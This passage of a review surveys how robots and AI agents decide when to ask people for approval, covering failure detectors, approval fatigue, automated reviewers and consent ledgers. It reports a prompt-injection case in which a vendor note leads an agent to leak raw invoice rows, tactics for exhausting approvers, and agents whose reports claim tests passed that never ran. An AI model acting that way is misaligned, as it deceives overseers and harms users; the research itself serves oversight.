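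*SAFE* (2025) tested how well failure detectors for general-purpose robots work on new tasks. It reports the chance that a detector gives a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The researchers' detector, which uses the internal signals of the robot's model, reached 81% on tasks like those it had trained on and 78% on new ones. One detector that measured distance from known examples fell from 81% to 74%, and random network distillation fell from 75% to 66%.

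*SAFE* also argues that treating every unfamiliar case as a failure is too restrictive, because general-purpose robots constantly meet new tasks. They succeed at perhaps 30% to 60% of new tasks without extra training, so an alarm on every new task would often be false. However, a detector that ignores novelty has to rely on its guarantee. *SAFE* sets its threshold by conformal prediction on familiar tasks, and the guarantee from that method also requires new cases to resemble the old ones.

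### Fleets that share a few people

Since KnowNo, researchers have concentrated on letting a few people support many robots that learn as they work. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, which uses predictions to determine when to call a person. Its world model predicts several possible futures from recent camera images. One detector then checks whether those futures resemble earlier failures, and another measures how far they are from familiar situations.

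As in ThriftyDAgger, the two signals worked better together. On a simulated task that involved setting a mug in a coffee machine, the researchers compared the alarms with when a person watching the robot chose to step in. Agreement was 85% for novelty alone, 87% for predicted failure alone and 99% for both together.

Sirius-Fleet also adjusts how readily each robot asks for help. When people still do nearly all the work on a task, it flags predicted futures that are more unusual than about 78% of known examples. As the robot needs less help, that threshold rises to about 94%. People had to watch everything in the first round but responded only to alarms in the next two. With human help, the robots succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation and in the real world, while the amount of help they needed fell. The study had only five operators and one type of robot arm.

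This is a sensible way to adjust requests about failure, but it could be dangerous for side effects, because finishing past tasks without help doesn't show that anyone approved of the effects.

In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), several robots share a queue for human help. When a robot detects a likely failure, it adds a request, and the system assigns the earliest request to a free operator. To detect failures, the system measures how closely the whole attempt so far matches the nearest human demonstration. When the robot poured marbles into a bowl, this detector's balanced accuracy was 95%, compared with 65% for a method that measured only how unfamiliar the current moment was. When it hung a mug on a holder, the figures were 80% and 52%.

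Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius, a method that needs a person to watch full time. After two rounds of further training, the rate of human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points for ARMADA and 8.8 for Sirius. ARMADA needed more help than Sirius at first, partly because of how it deals with accidents. If a robot tips over a cup of marbles, it "rewinds" by moving back to an earlier position, but a person has to pick up the marbles and restore the scene.

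The detector sometimes raised false alarms when a robot was slow but successful, and it recognised some early failures late. It reacts after a movement has already gone wrong, and it cannot judge a new task without demonstrations of that task. Similar monitors, such as those in *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), detect task failures, but a robot can respond to their alarms without calling a person.

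Yu and colleagues also measured how long operators spent helping during 20-minute sessions, and they counted more time as better because each intervention produces training data. With three robots instead of one, they collected more than twice as much. Valuing more operator time makes sense for a company training robots. But someone asked to approve a deletion gains little from being kept busy, so a method designed to collect useful corrections may send an approver too many requests.

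### Help-seeking robots in 2026

Commercial robots already relied on remote helpers before most of this work. In a statement from around January 2024, reproduced in *CostNav* (2025), a delivery-robot company estimated that its robots could navigate more than 80% of their environment on their own. Remote operators supervised them by video and helped at road crossings or when something blocked the way.

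*HELP* (2026) splits supervision into two jobs. A floor operator watches the robots on site, resets them and can order a takeover. A teleoperator uses a virtual-reality headset to control whichever robot needs help, and so doesn't have to watch every robot. A predictive model can also order a takeover, and the floor operator may notice problems that the model misses.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) comes closer to estimating the value of an interruption. Its exploring robot predicts how well it will do alone and how much a person could help, and sends more alerts when help seems likely to be useful. In simulation, this worked better than asking at a fixed threshold. In a study with real people and a physical robot, average workload on a standard questionnaire was 51.5, 43.8 and 39.5 in the three conditions, and the learned alerts significantly reduced it. The result comes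 from one exploration task in one environment.

Direct measurements of workload like these matter because a method can reduce requests in simulation without making anyone's job easier. For example, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a robot to imitate a person's decisions about when to step in, so that it asks for help less often as it improves. This method needed fewer interventions than the methods it was compared with, but the tests involved no real people.

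### Failing at the task and causing a side effect

Nearly all of these robots ask because they might fail at the task or are unsure what the person wants. Like ReAP, ThriftyDAgger assigns no risk to a broken vase if the robot still completes its task. Hoque and colleagues mention the difficulty of putting something on a shelf "without disturbing nearby objects", but their risk score would count the disturbance only if it prevented the robot from reaching its goal or if the designer had made leaving the objects undisturbed part of the goal.

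KnowNo's metal bowl is a closer case, because putting it in the microwave could damage the microwave or start a fire. Yet the robot asks only because there are two bowls and the instruction doesn't specify which. If the metal bowl were the only one on the counter, the instruction would be clear, and the robot might microwave it without asking, depending on the probability its language model assigned to the person wanting something else.

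The conformal method could be applied to side effects by changing the labels. Instead of collecting 400 instructions with the right plan for each, researchers could collect 400 predicted effects and have the responsible people mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable. The agent would act if only "acceptable" passed the cutoff, refuse if only "unacceptable" did, and ask if both did. But because unacceptable effects are rare, the agent could wrongly approve all of them and still meet a 10% error target. Researchers would need to calibrate separately on unacceptable effects, and collecting 400 of those would take far longer than 1.5 hours.

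Sirius-Fleet gets labels from another source, human interventions. It treats the moments before each one as examples of failure, whatever the person's reason for stepping in. If an operator takes over to save a vase, the detector can learn to raise an alarm the next time the robot's arm swings towards one. It can learn this only from operators who watch for vases as well as failed grasps and who step in before the vase falls.

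## How many approval requests can a person judge well?

Most of the methods described so far assume that people answer correctly. But if someone approves a deletion without reading the request, it makes no difference how carefully the agent chose its question. When Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it published a test of how often people do this.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

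The testers refused 143 of these commands, a *catch rate* (the share of unacceptable requests that an approver refuses) of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate did not change.

Approval fatigue can explain only part of this result. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early, before they had much time to tire. Some of the later drop may have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

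Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, as it did with its figures on permission rules. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on real files, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the harmful ones.

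The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed in a post the next day with the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through hidden instructions. He looked for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

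### What does an approval rate show?

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so even careful reviewers would approve most of them. If 5 actions in 1,000 were unacceptable, for example, a perfect approver would approve 99.5%.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with doctors who dismiss most of the alerts on their screens. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% is closer to that measure than the 97% is, though it compares different people instead of following the same ones.

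Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But a user can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice one dangerous step in a plan they otherwise liked.

Approvals can also mislead an agent that learns from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. An agent that treated every approval as a considered judgement would conclude that its user accepts nearly anything.

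People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

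The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, the group that judged every action blocked about 60%, and automated review blocked about 54%. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person can welcome an action they didn't request.

Yan's participants considered only 18 actions and had just practised on examples. Purchases and messages are also easier to judge than shell commands. Perhaps most importantly, more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

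### Alarms, warnings and rare targets

Hospital monitors raise many alarms that need no response. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* reports on 36 nurses filmed at a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions called for action in intensive care, and only 1.0% did on a general ward. In intensive care, nurses took an estimated 2.8 minutes to respond when a patient's monitor had produced fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes when it had produced at least 80. The sample was too small to rule out other explanations for the slower responses, such as how ill the patients were.

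A larger study by the same group did not find this effect. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, but the number of recent needless alarms did not affect response time. Nurses responded in 5.5 minutes when the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, compared with 10.7 minutes otherwise. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. These nurses seem to have been estimating how likely each alarm was to matter, not just becoming fatigued.

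*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied reminders that appeared when 112 clinicians opened a patient's record. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. But new reminders did not lose their effect over the following months. This suggests that if an agent asks many questions at once, or repeats the same question, people may pay less attention to its requests than if it asks occasionally over a long period.

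The evidence on hospital alarms is weaker than the amount of research suggests. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of 32 publications, found that researchers relied mainly on questionnaires and observation, and rarely on laboratory tests. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a more recent review by Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led them to silence or ignore alarms. That figure doesn't show how many alarms they ignored or whether those alarms mattered.

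People heed many warnings. *Alice in Warningland* observed more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warning* (2018) asked over 6,000 users why they had heeded or ignored a real warning. Their reasons varied with the context, and habituation was not the dominant problem. However, most people rarely see browser warnings, unlike permission prompts from a coding agent.

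People looking for something dangerous among many harmless things also tend to miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would report one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Professional screeners and radiologists did not reliably differ from novices.

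The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias. The effect was also larger when people learned immediately after each image whether they had been right, and approvers seldom get such feedback. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 participants, gives another explanation in its title. Under either explanation, a person who isn't tired could miss a dangerous request simply because nearly every earlier request was harmless.

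### How many alerts are real?

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 5 of which are unacceptable, and a detector flags 80% of the unacceptable actions and 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 4 unacceptable actions and about 100 of the 995 harmless ones, so about 1 alert in 26 is real. If it flagged only 1% of the harmless actions, there would be about 10 false alarms alongside the same 4 real alerts, and about 2 alerts in 7 would be real.

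In practice, a stricter detector would probably miss more unacceptable actions. Suppose it has a false-alarm rate of 1% but flags only 3 of the 5. A perfect approver would then stop 3 unacceptable actions instead of the 4 that the first detector flags. An approver with a catch rate of 13.6% would stop only about 0.5 of those 4. The stricter detector would do better if reading about 13 alerts instead of 104 raised that approver's catch rate above 18%.

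The research on rare targets gives some reason to expect such an improvement, and there is evidence that alerts can be reduced without increasing harm. Philips (2026), which sells patient monitors, summarises a study in which a hospital cut the median number of alarms by 75% in one unit and 82% in another. Cardiac and respiratory emergencies, urgent transfers to intensive care and deaths did not increase. The reduction was still 74% after two years.

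### Is an unreliable approver worth asking?

The earlier three-option rule, for choosing between acting, asking and taking a detour, assumed that the approver always answers correctly. Suppose instead that the approver refuses an unacceptable effect with probability *r* and never refuses an acceptable one. As before, *q* is the probability that the effect is unacceptable, *H* the harm if it is, *b* the burden of the detour and *c* the burden of asking. The expected loss from asking is now

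*c* + *q*[*rb* + (1 − *r*)*H*],

because a mistaken approval leads to the full harm. Asking is better than acting when

*q* > *c* / [*r*(*H* − *b*)],

and better than the detour when

*q* < (*b* − *c*) / [*rb* + (1 − *r*)*H*].

With the earlier values of 100 for *H*, 10 for *b* and 1 for *c*, the range in which asking is best shrinks quickly as the catch rate falls.

| Approver's catch rate | Asking is best when *q* is between |
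|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% and 90% |
| 60% | 1.9% and 19.6% |
| 17% | 6.5% and 10.6% |
| 13.6% | 8.2% and 10.3% |
| 5% | Never |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, the agent should delete the cache if *q* is below about 8.2% and take the nine-hour detour if *q* is above about 10.3%. Between those limits, asking is the best option, but only slightly. When *q* is 10%, the expected loss is 9.8 for asking and 10 for either alternative. If the catch rate is below about 11%, asking is never the best option.

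This calculation is only an illustration, because the 13.6% comes from paid testers reading shell commands. A colleague who receives a clear question about her own folder would probably do much better. The agent also can't skip asking for permission it needs just because she tends to click "yes". But the calculation shows that, for many doubtful effects, an agent with an inattentive approver should look for a way to avoid the effect instead of relying on approval.

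### Budgets and clusters

People who receive too many prompts may stop reviewing them, which a query budget is meant to prevent. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed, and 80 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected involved automatic approval.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated an approver who judges the first *C* requests perfectly. With each further request, the catch rate falls by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. The agent's 125 proposed actions were mostly hard to judge, and a language model scored their risk. With *C* at 25, asking about every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while asking about only the riskiest 64% let through 42%. With *C* at 50, the best share to ask about was the riskiest 72%, which let through 22% of the dangerous actions, compared with 39% when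 asking about every action.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that approvers tire, and the simulation doesn't show how quickly real ones do. Anthropic's figures of 17% and 5% give a rough idea of the decline, but they start far below the perfect judgement Turan assumes. Nobody can yet say, for example, that a person judges 20 requests a day well but 40 badly.

The simulation shows why a question can do more harm than the interruption itself. Suppose one unacceptable request is still to come, and an extra question now makes the person two percentage points less likely to catch it. With the values used above, this adds 0.02 × 90, or 1.8, to the expected loss, more than the loss of 1 from asking.

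A hard budget can fail when dangerous cases cluster. Suppose the server agent may ask five questions a day. For 19 days, only one action a day deserves a question. On the twentieth day, the agent moves everyone's files to a new disk, and 40 actions deserve one. The average is about three a day, well within the budget, but on the day of the move the agent can't ask about 35 of the 40. If it goes ahead with those 35 anyway, the budget removes the protection when people need it most.

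An attacker could cause the same failure by provoking five trivial questions first. Without a budget, the attacker could instead try to exhaust the approver. In Turan's simulation, when an agent asked about 88% of routine actions, a malicious action had a 40% chance of approval after 50 harmless ones. When the agent asked about only 26% of routine actions, the attack took about 100 harmless actions to work.

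When the budget runs out, the agent should avoid causing the remaining effects, even if it has to take a detour or stop. It could also treat a cluster of doubtful actions as a reason to discuss the whole task. Claude Code has a similar rule. It returns to manual approval when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This involves a person when problems cluster, but may also give them a long run of prompts to judge.

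Standing rules save fewer questions than one might expect. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the average number of prompts fell only from 18 to 10.9. The rules did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. A person had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group.

### Batches, delays and planted tests

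A person switches tasks less often when an agent asks several questions together, as the earlier calculation for 12 folders showed. Some systems ask for approval of a whole plan, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways to reduce approval fatigue. But a person can approve a list as carelessly as a single command. If Ancker and colleagues' 30% drop applied to each extra item in a list, people would respond to an item in a list of four about a third as often as to one on its own. Their result is a correlation among clinicians, so it can't give an exact limit, but it supports using short lists of similar effects. If one of the 12 folders belongs to a colleague, the agent should ask about it separately.

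A timed confirmation keeps the "approve" button inactive for a few seconds so that the person has time to read. Evidence from visual search gives little reason to expect this to help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists forced delays among the remedies that failed to eliminate people's tendency to miss rare targets, although Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a delay reduced it. A delay also doesn't ensure that the person reads the prompt, and five seconds on each of 100 prompts a day would take more than eight minutes.

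Planting known targets has worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search 250 ordinary images for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the images contained a T. In one block of the task, about half of the students also saw 50 extra images scattered among the ordinary ones, each with a T that the researchers pointed out afterwards. Those students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with hardly any false alarms. Airport scanners similarly project fictitious weapons into images of real luggage.

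A coding agent's developer could likewise insert fake dangerous requests that would do nothing if approved. This would add prompts, however, and Becker and colleagues found that the benefit was largely limited to targets like the planted ones. That is a serious weakness for unfamiliar side effects, because practice at refusing fake commands that wipe a disk might not help someone notice that an agent is about to make a salary file public.

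### Letting an automated reviewer go first

If an automated reviewer handles routine actions, people have fewer requests to judge. Anthropic's results suggest that having a person check every action as well adds little protection. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, with a person still reading every prompt.

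Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This is some evidence that automated review's advantage extends beyond the test environment. But users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data, so they don't show how often harm occurs in general.

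An automated reviewer is not always better. In Yan's experiment, it blocked slightly less overreach than people who judged every action did. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, also objects that users may have little or no control over how such a reviewer decides.

An automated reviewer also can't give permission on a colleague's behalf. It can detect that deleting her cache is irreversible and that the user never mentioned her files, but it can't determine whether she still needs them. Its most useful job would be to settle the hundreds of routine commands she has no reason to see, so that a question about her own folder is one of the very few she receives.

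## What must an approval request show?

A person who receives few requests and reads each one carefully can still approve something harmful if the request leaves out what makes it harmful. Suppose the server agent is allowed to move files, and the user routinely lets it empty the temporary folder. The agent moves the colleague's cache into that folder and then asks, "Empty the temporary folder?" without mentioning the cache.

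*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may use the sending tool, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is unacceptable only because the agent earlier copied the raw rows into the file, and the request doesn't show that step.

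Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, because a person can recognise it only by connecting the request with what came before. A *local* violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

Even a single command can have effects that aren't clear from its text, like the build command that deleted source code in CAPER's example. In 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. An effects report would help with such commands, but the invoice case also requires a record of where the file came from.

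### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues built the *Cumulative Consent Ledger* to assemble this history for the approver. Its recorder, which the agent can't alter, logs each operation with the actual arguments and observed effects, and never relies on the agent's description of its own work.

The ledger also tracks the sources of every file. When the agent reads files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and writes a new file *z*′, the new file inherits all of their sources:

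*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ),

where *L*(*z*) is the set of sources recorded for file *z*. This is a cautious rule, since the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. It also means that a file of genuine totals has the raw rows among its sources. To tell the permitted file from the forbidden one, the ledger has to check how the agent made the file as well as what it came from.

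Before a consequential action, the ledger works out the combined effect and prepares an approval request. The request contains a quotation of the user's original restriction, the exact tool, file and recipient, and a statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. Each part of the statement links to recorded events that the approver can open. The approver still has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction, because the request doesn't include that judgment. "This file contains 412 invoice rows" would be harder to misread than "comes from raw invoice rows", which could also describe a file of totals.

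Internally, the ledger classifies each action as allowed, a violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that the record is incomplete, perhaps because a program changed the file without the recorder capturing it. Treating missing evidence as safe could hide violations in unrecorded steps, but treating it as a violation would flag many harmless actions, and people might stop believing the ledger. The distinction also helps the approver, who should refuse a violation but can often resolve an unknown by opening the file.

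### Do people decide better with it?

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
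| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. The ledger and the full log contained the same facts, so the difference between them should reflect how the facts were organised. After adjusting for participant and scenario, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. But the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. The evidence is stronger that it saved time, about five seconds per decision. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

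The drop in approvals of legitimate requests looks small here, but it would matter more if unsafe requests were rare. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people approve the same shares of unsafe and legitimate requests as in the study. Compared with the short description, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. The shares would probably change, since people refuse less often when bad requests are rare. Still, these estimates are a good reason to save the full display for a few requests with serious consequences.

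### Can the ledger find the effects by itself?

The researchers assumed that the statements shown to participants were correct. A separate test without participants measured how often the ledger's monitor could find violations itself. The monitor flagged 107 of 120 unsafe cases, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. Of 120 harmless cases, it flagged five and returned "unknown" for two.

The monitor flagged 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. Removing the links between files and their sources lowered the cumulative figure to 60%, and removing all memory of earlier steps lowered it to 20%. When the monitor couldn't compare actions with the user's restriction, it flagged only 37.5%. That result is discouraging for unfamiliar side effects, because the user often hasn't stated a restriction that covers them.

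Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. In tests of two small language models on tasks containing hidden instructions, the gate reduced unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the gate, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. But when part of the record was missing, blocking every unknown cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending unknowns to a person instead, with a note of what evidence is missing.

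### Who should describe the effect?

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could make people trust the system when they shouldn't. They have not yet tested whether approvers would notice the error, but studies of people checking agents' work give some reason to worry that they wouldn't.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise an agent that uses a web browser. In one session, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. The researchers later tested a redesigned display on 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

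Links to evidence help only if people check the right evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some tasks than on others.

The agent is a poor choice to write the description. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their recorded actions, using a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report included about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had not run any. These reports came after the work,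 so they don't show how accurately agents describe an action in advance. But an agent that misunderstands a command will probably misdescribe it.

Attackers can also exploit descriptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to take advantage of people's trust in automation.

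A system also cannot rely entirely on a tool's description. Yan built a classifier that uses a tool's name and description to predict what type of action it performs, such as spending or deleting. It agreed with human reviewers on the main type of action for 90 of 100 tools it had not seen before. But it classifies what a tool can do in general rather than what a particular use of it will do, and a malicious tool could have a misleading description.

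The factual part of a request should therefore come from a recorder or a trial run that the agent doesn't control. The agent can add its purpose and the alternatives, if these are labelled as its own account. In the request about the cache, the system would write the line that names the colleague's folder, and the agent would add the line about compressing the archive.

### Tying approval to what the person reviewed

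Suppose the colleague reads a good request on Monday and agrees to let the agent delete her cache. On Tuesday she saves new results in the same folder, and on Wednesday the agent deletes the folder. The log contains her approval, but she never agreed to lose Tuesday's results.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, argue that a log entry such as "Alice approved" should not be enough to authorise an action, because it doesn't identify what she approved or which rules applied. In their design, the agent can't carry out an irreversible action itself. A separate program, the *adapter*, holds the only credential for the action and uses it only if four conditions hold:

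1. The steps that the workflow actually took passed through the required approval.
2. The decision used the version of the rules, and the state of the approval record, that the system fixed at the start.
3. The item is the one the person approved. The adapter checks this by comparing *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from an item's contents.
4. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, that decision or rule passes its own checks.

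The approval record also keeps the evidence the approver saw. In the cache example, Tuesday's results would change the folder's hash, so the adapter would not delete the folder until the colleague had looked again.

The fourth condition matters because old approvals often don't fit new cases. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed past decisions about AI writing suggestions, reusing an earlier decision whenever the preceding text and the prompt template matched exactly. This would have avoided 72% of the reviews, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the writer had chosen. The matching rule probably left out something that mattered to the writers.

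The evidence for the design is limited because the researchers tested it on 271,035 records of past work and on synthetic plans, not in a live system. The tests show that a system can build and check such records, but not that doing so prevents harm. The design also fails if the agent can access the credential, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials. Their permission prompts leave no approval record for a later program to check. GitHub's controls tie approval to a particular version of the code, but not to the evidence or the rules. Even a valid record can't show that the person decided correctly.

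### One action, a batch or a plan?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that 15 of 21 deployed systems asked for approval during a task as of April 2026. Most asked about one command or call at a time. Claude Code showed the raw command, while the general-purpose agent Manus and ChatGPT's Actions feature showed little more than "Allow this action?" A request for a single action can be precise, but it leaves out earlier steps unless it includes something like the ledger.

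Requests that cover several actions are less common. The survey's example of a system that bundles related actions before they happen is IsolateGPT, a research prototype. Among deployed systems, the coding agent Devin comes closest, because it asks people to review its accumulated code changes before they are merged into the project. A reviewer can see how the changes fit together, but the review can prevent harm only while the changes are still reversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a request made after an irreversible action only notifies the person. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found, however, that agents usually worked from start to finish and left users to inspect the final result.

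Devin also asks for approval of its plan before it starts. Claude Code has a similar mode. According to Anthropic's *SDK Permissions*, the agent in that mode can only read until it has presented a plan. A plan lets people reject the whole approach before any harm occurs, but it leaves out most of the details. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, a typical plan had 6 steps and a typical session had 59 actions, and agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. In the invoice case, a reviewer would have had no reason to reject the plan "reconcile the invoices and send the totals to the auditor."

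Some systems combine these approaches. Magentic-UI, the browser agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, lets the user edit the plan first and then asks again before an irreversible action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends a second request when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. In the server example, the user could approve a plan to clear temporary files and compress the archive, but the agent would need a separate answer from the colleague before touching her cache.

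A person can also answer by changing the proposed action instead of simply approving or rejecting it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details or add information before it runs. The colleague could let the agent delete everything except her March results, and her approval would cover only the revised command.

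## Do current AI agents stop and ask at the right moments?

Whether the agents people use in 2026 stop to ask for approval depends on some mix of the agent's own judgement, fixed rules that flag certain actions, and a separate model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. Tests suggest that the agent's own judgement is a weak safeguard. Separate reviewers catch most overreach in their developers' tests, but they usually block an action instead of asking anyone about it.

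### Fixed rules, with a judge for unclear cases

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and edits files. Its developers label every type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before taking an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with one that never is, such as scrolling down a page. Clicking a button falls under maybe because it might open a menu or place an order, so a language model looks at each click and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

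This *action guard* uses the model's judgement only for cases that a rule can't settle. It can fail if a developer wrongly labels an action "never irreversible", because the judge never reviews actions with that label.

The agent can also ask the user for help or clarification when it judges that it should. Mozannar and colleagues instruct it to do its best without the user first. They chose this wording by trying the system out, because they had no data showing when an interruption is right. The instruction makes sense for requests for help, but it would work badly for side effects. An agent that can delete a colleague's cache isn't stuck, so it would have no reason to ask.

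### Claude Code's automatic reviewer

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The agent can freely use tools that change nothing, such as search, and run commands that the user's narrow rules allow. It can also edit files inside the project, because version control lets the user review those edits. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

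The rule about project files leaves some files unprotected. Programmers often exclude files containing passwords or local settings from version control, so the agent could damage one without the classifier checking the edit or version control saving the old version.

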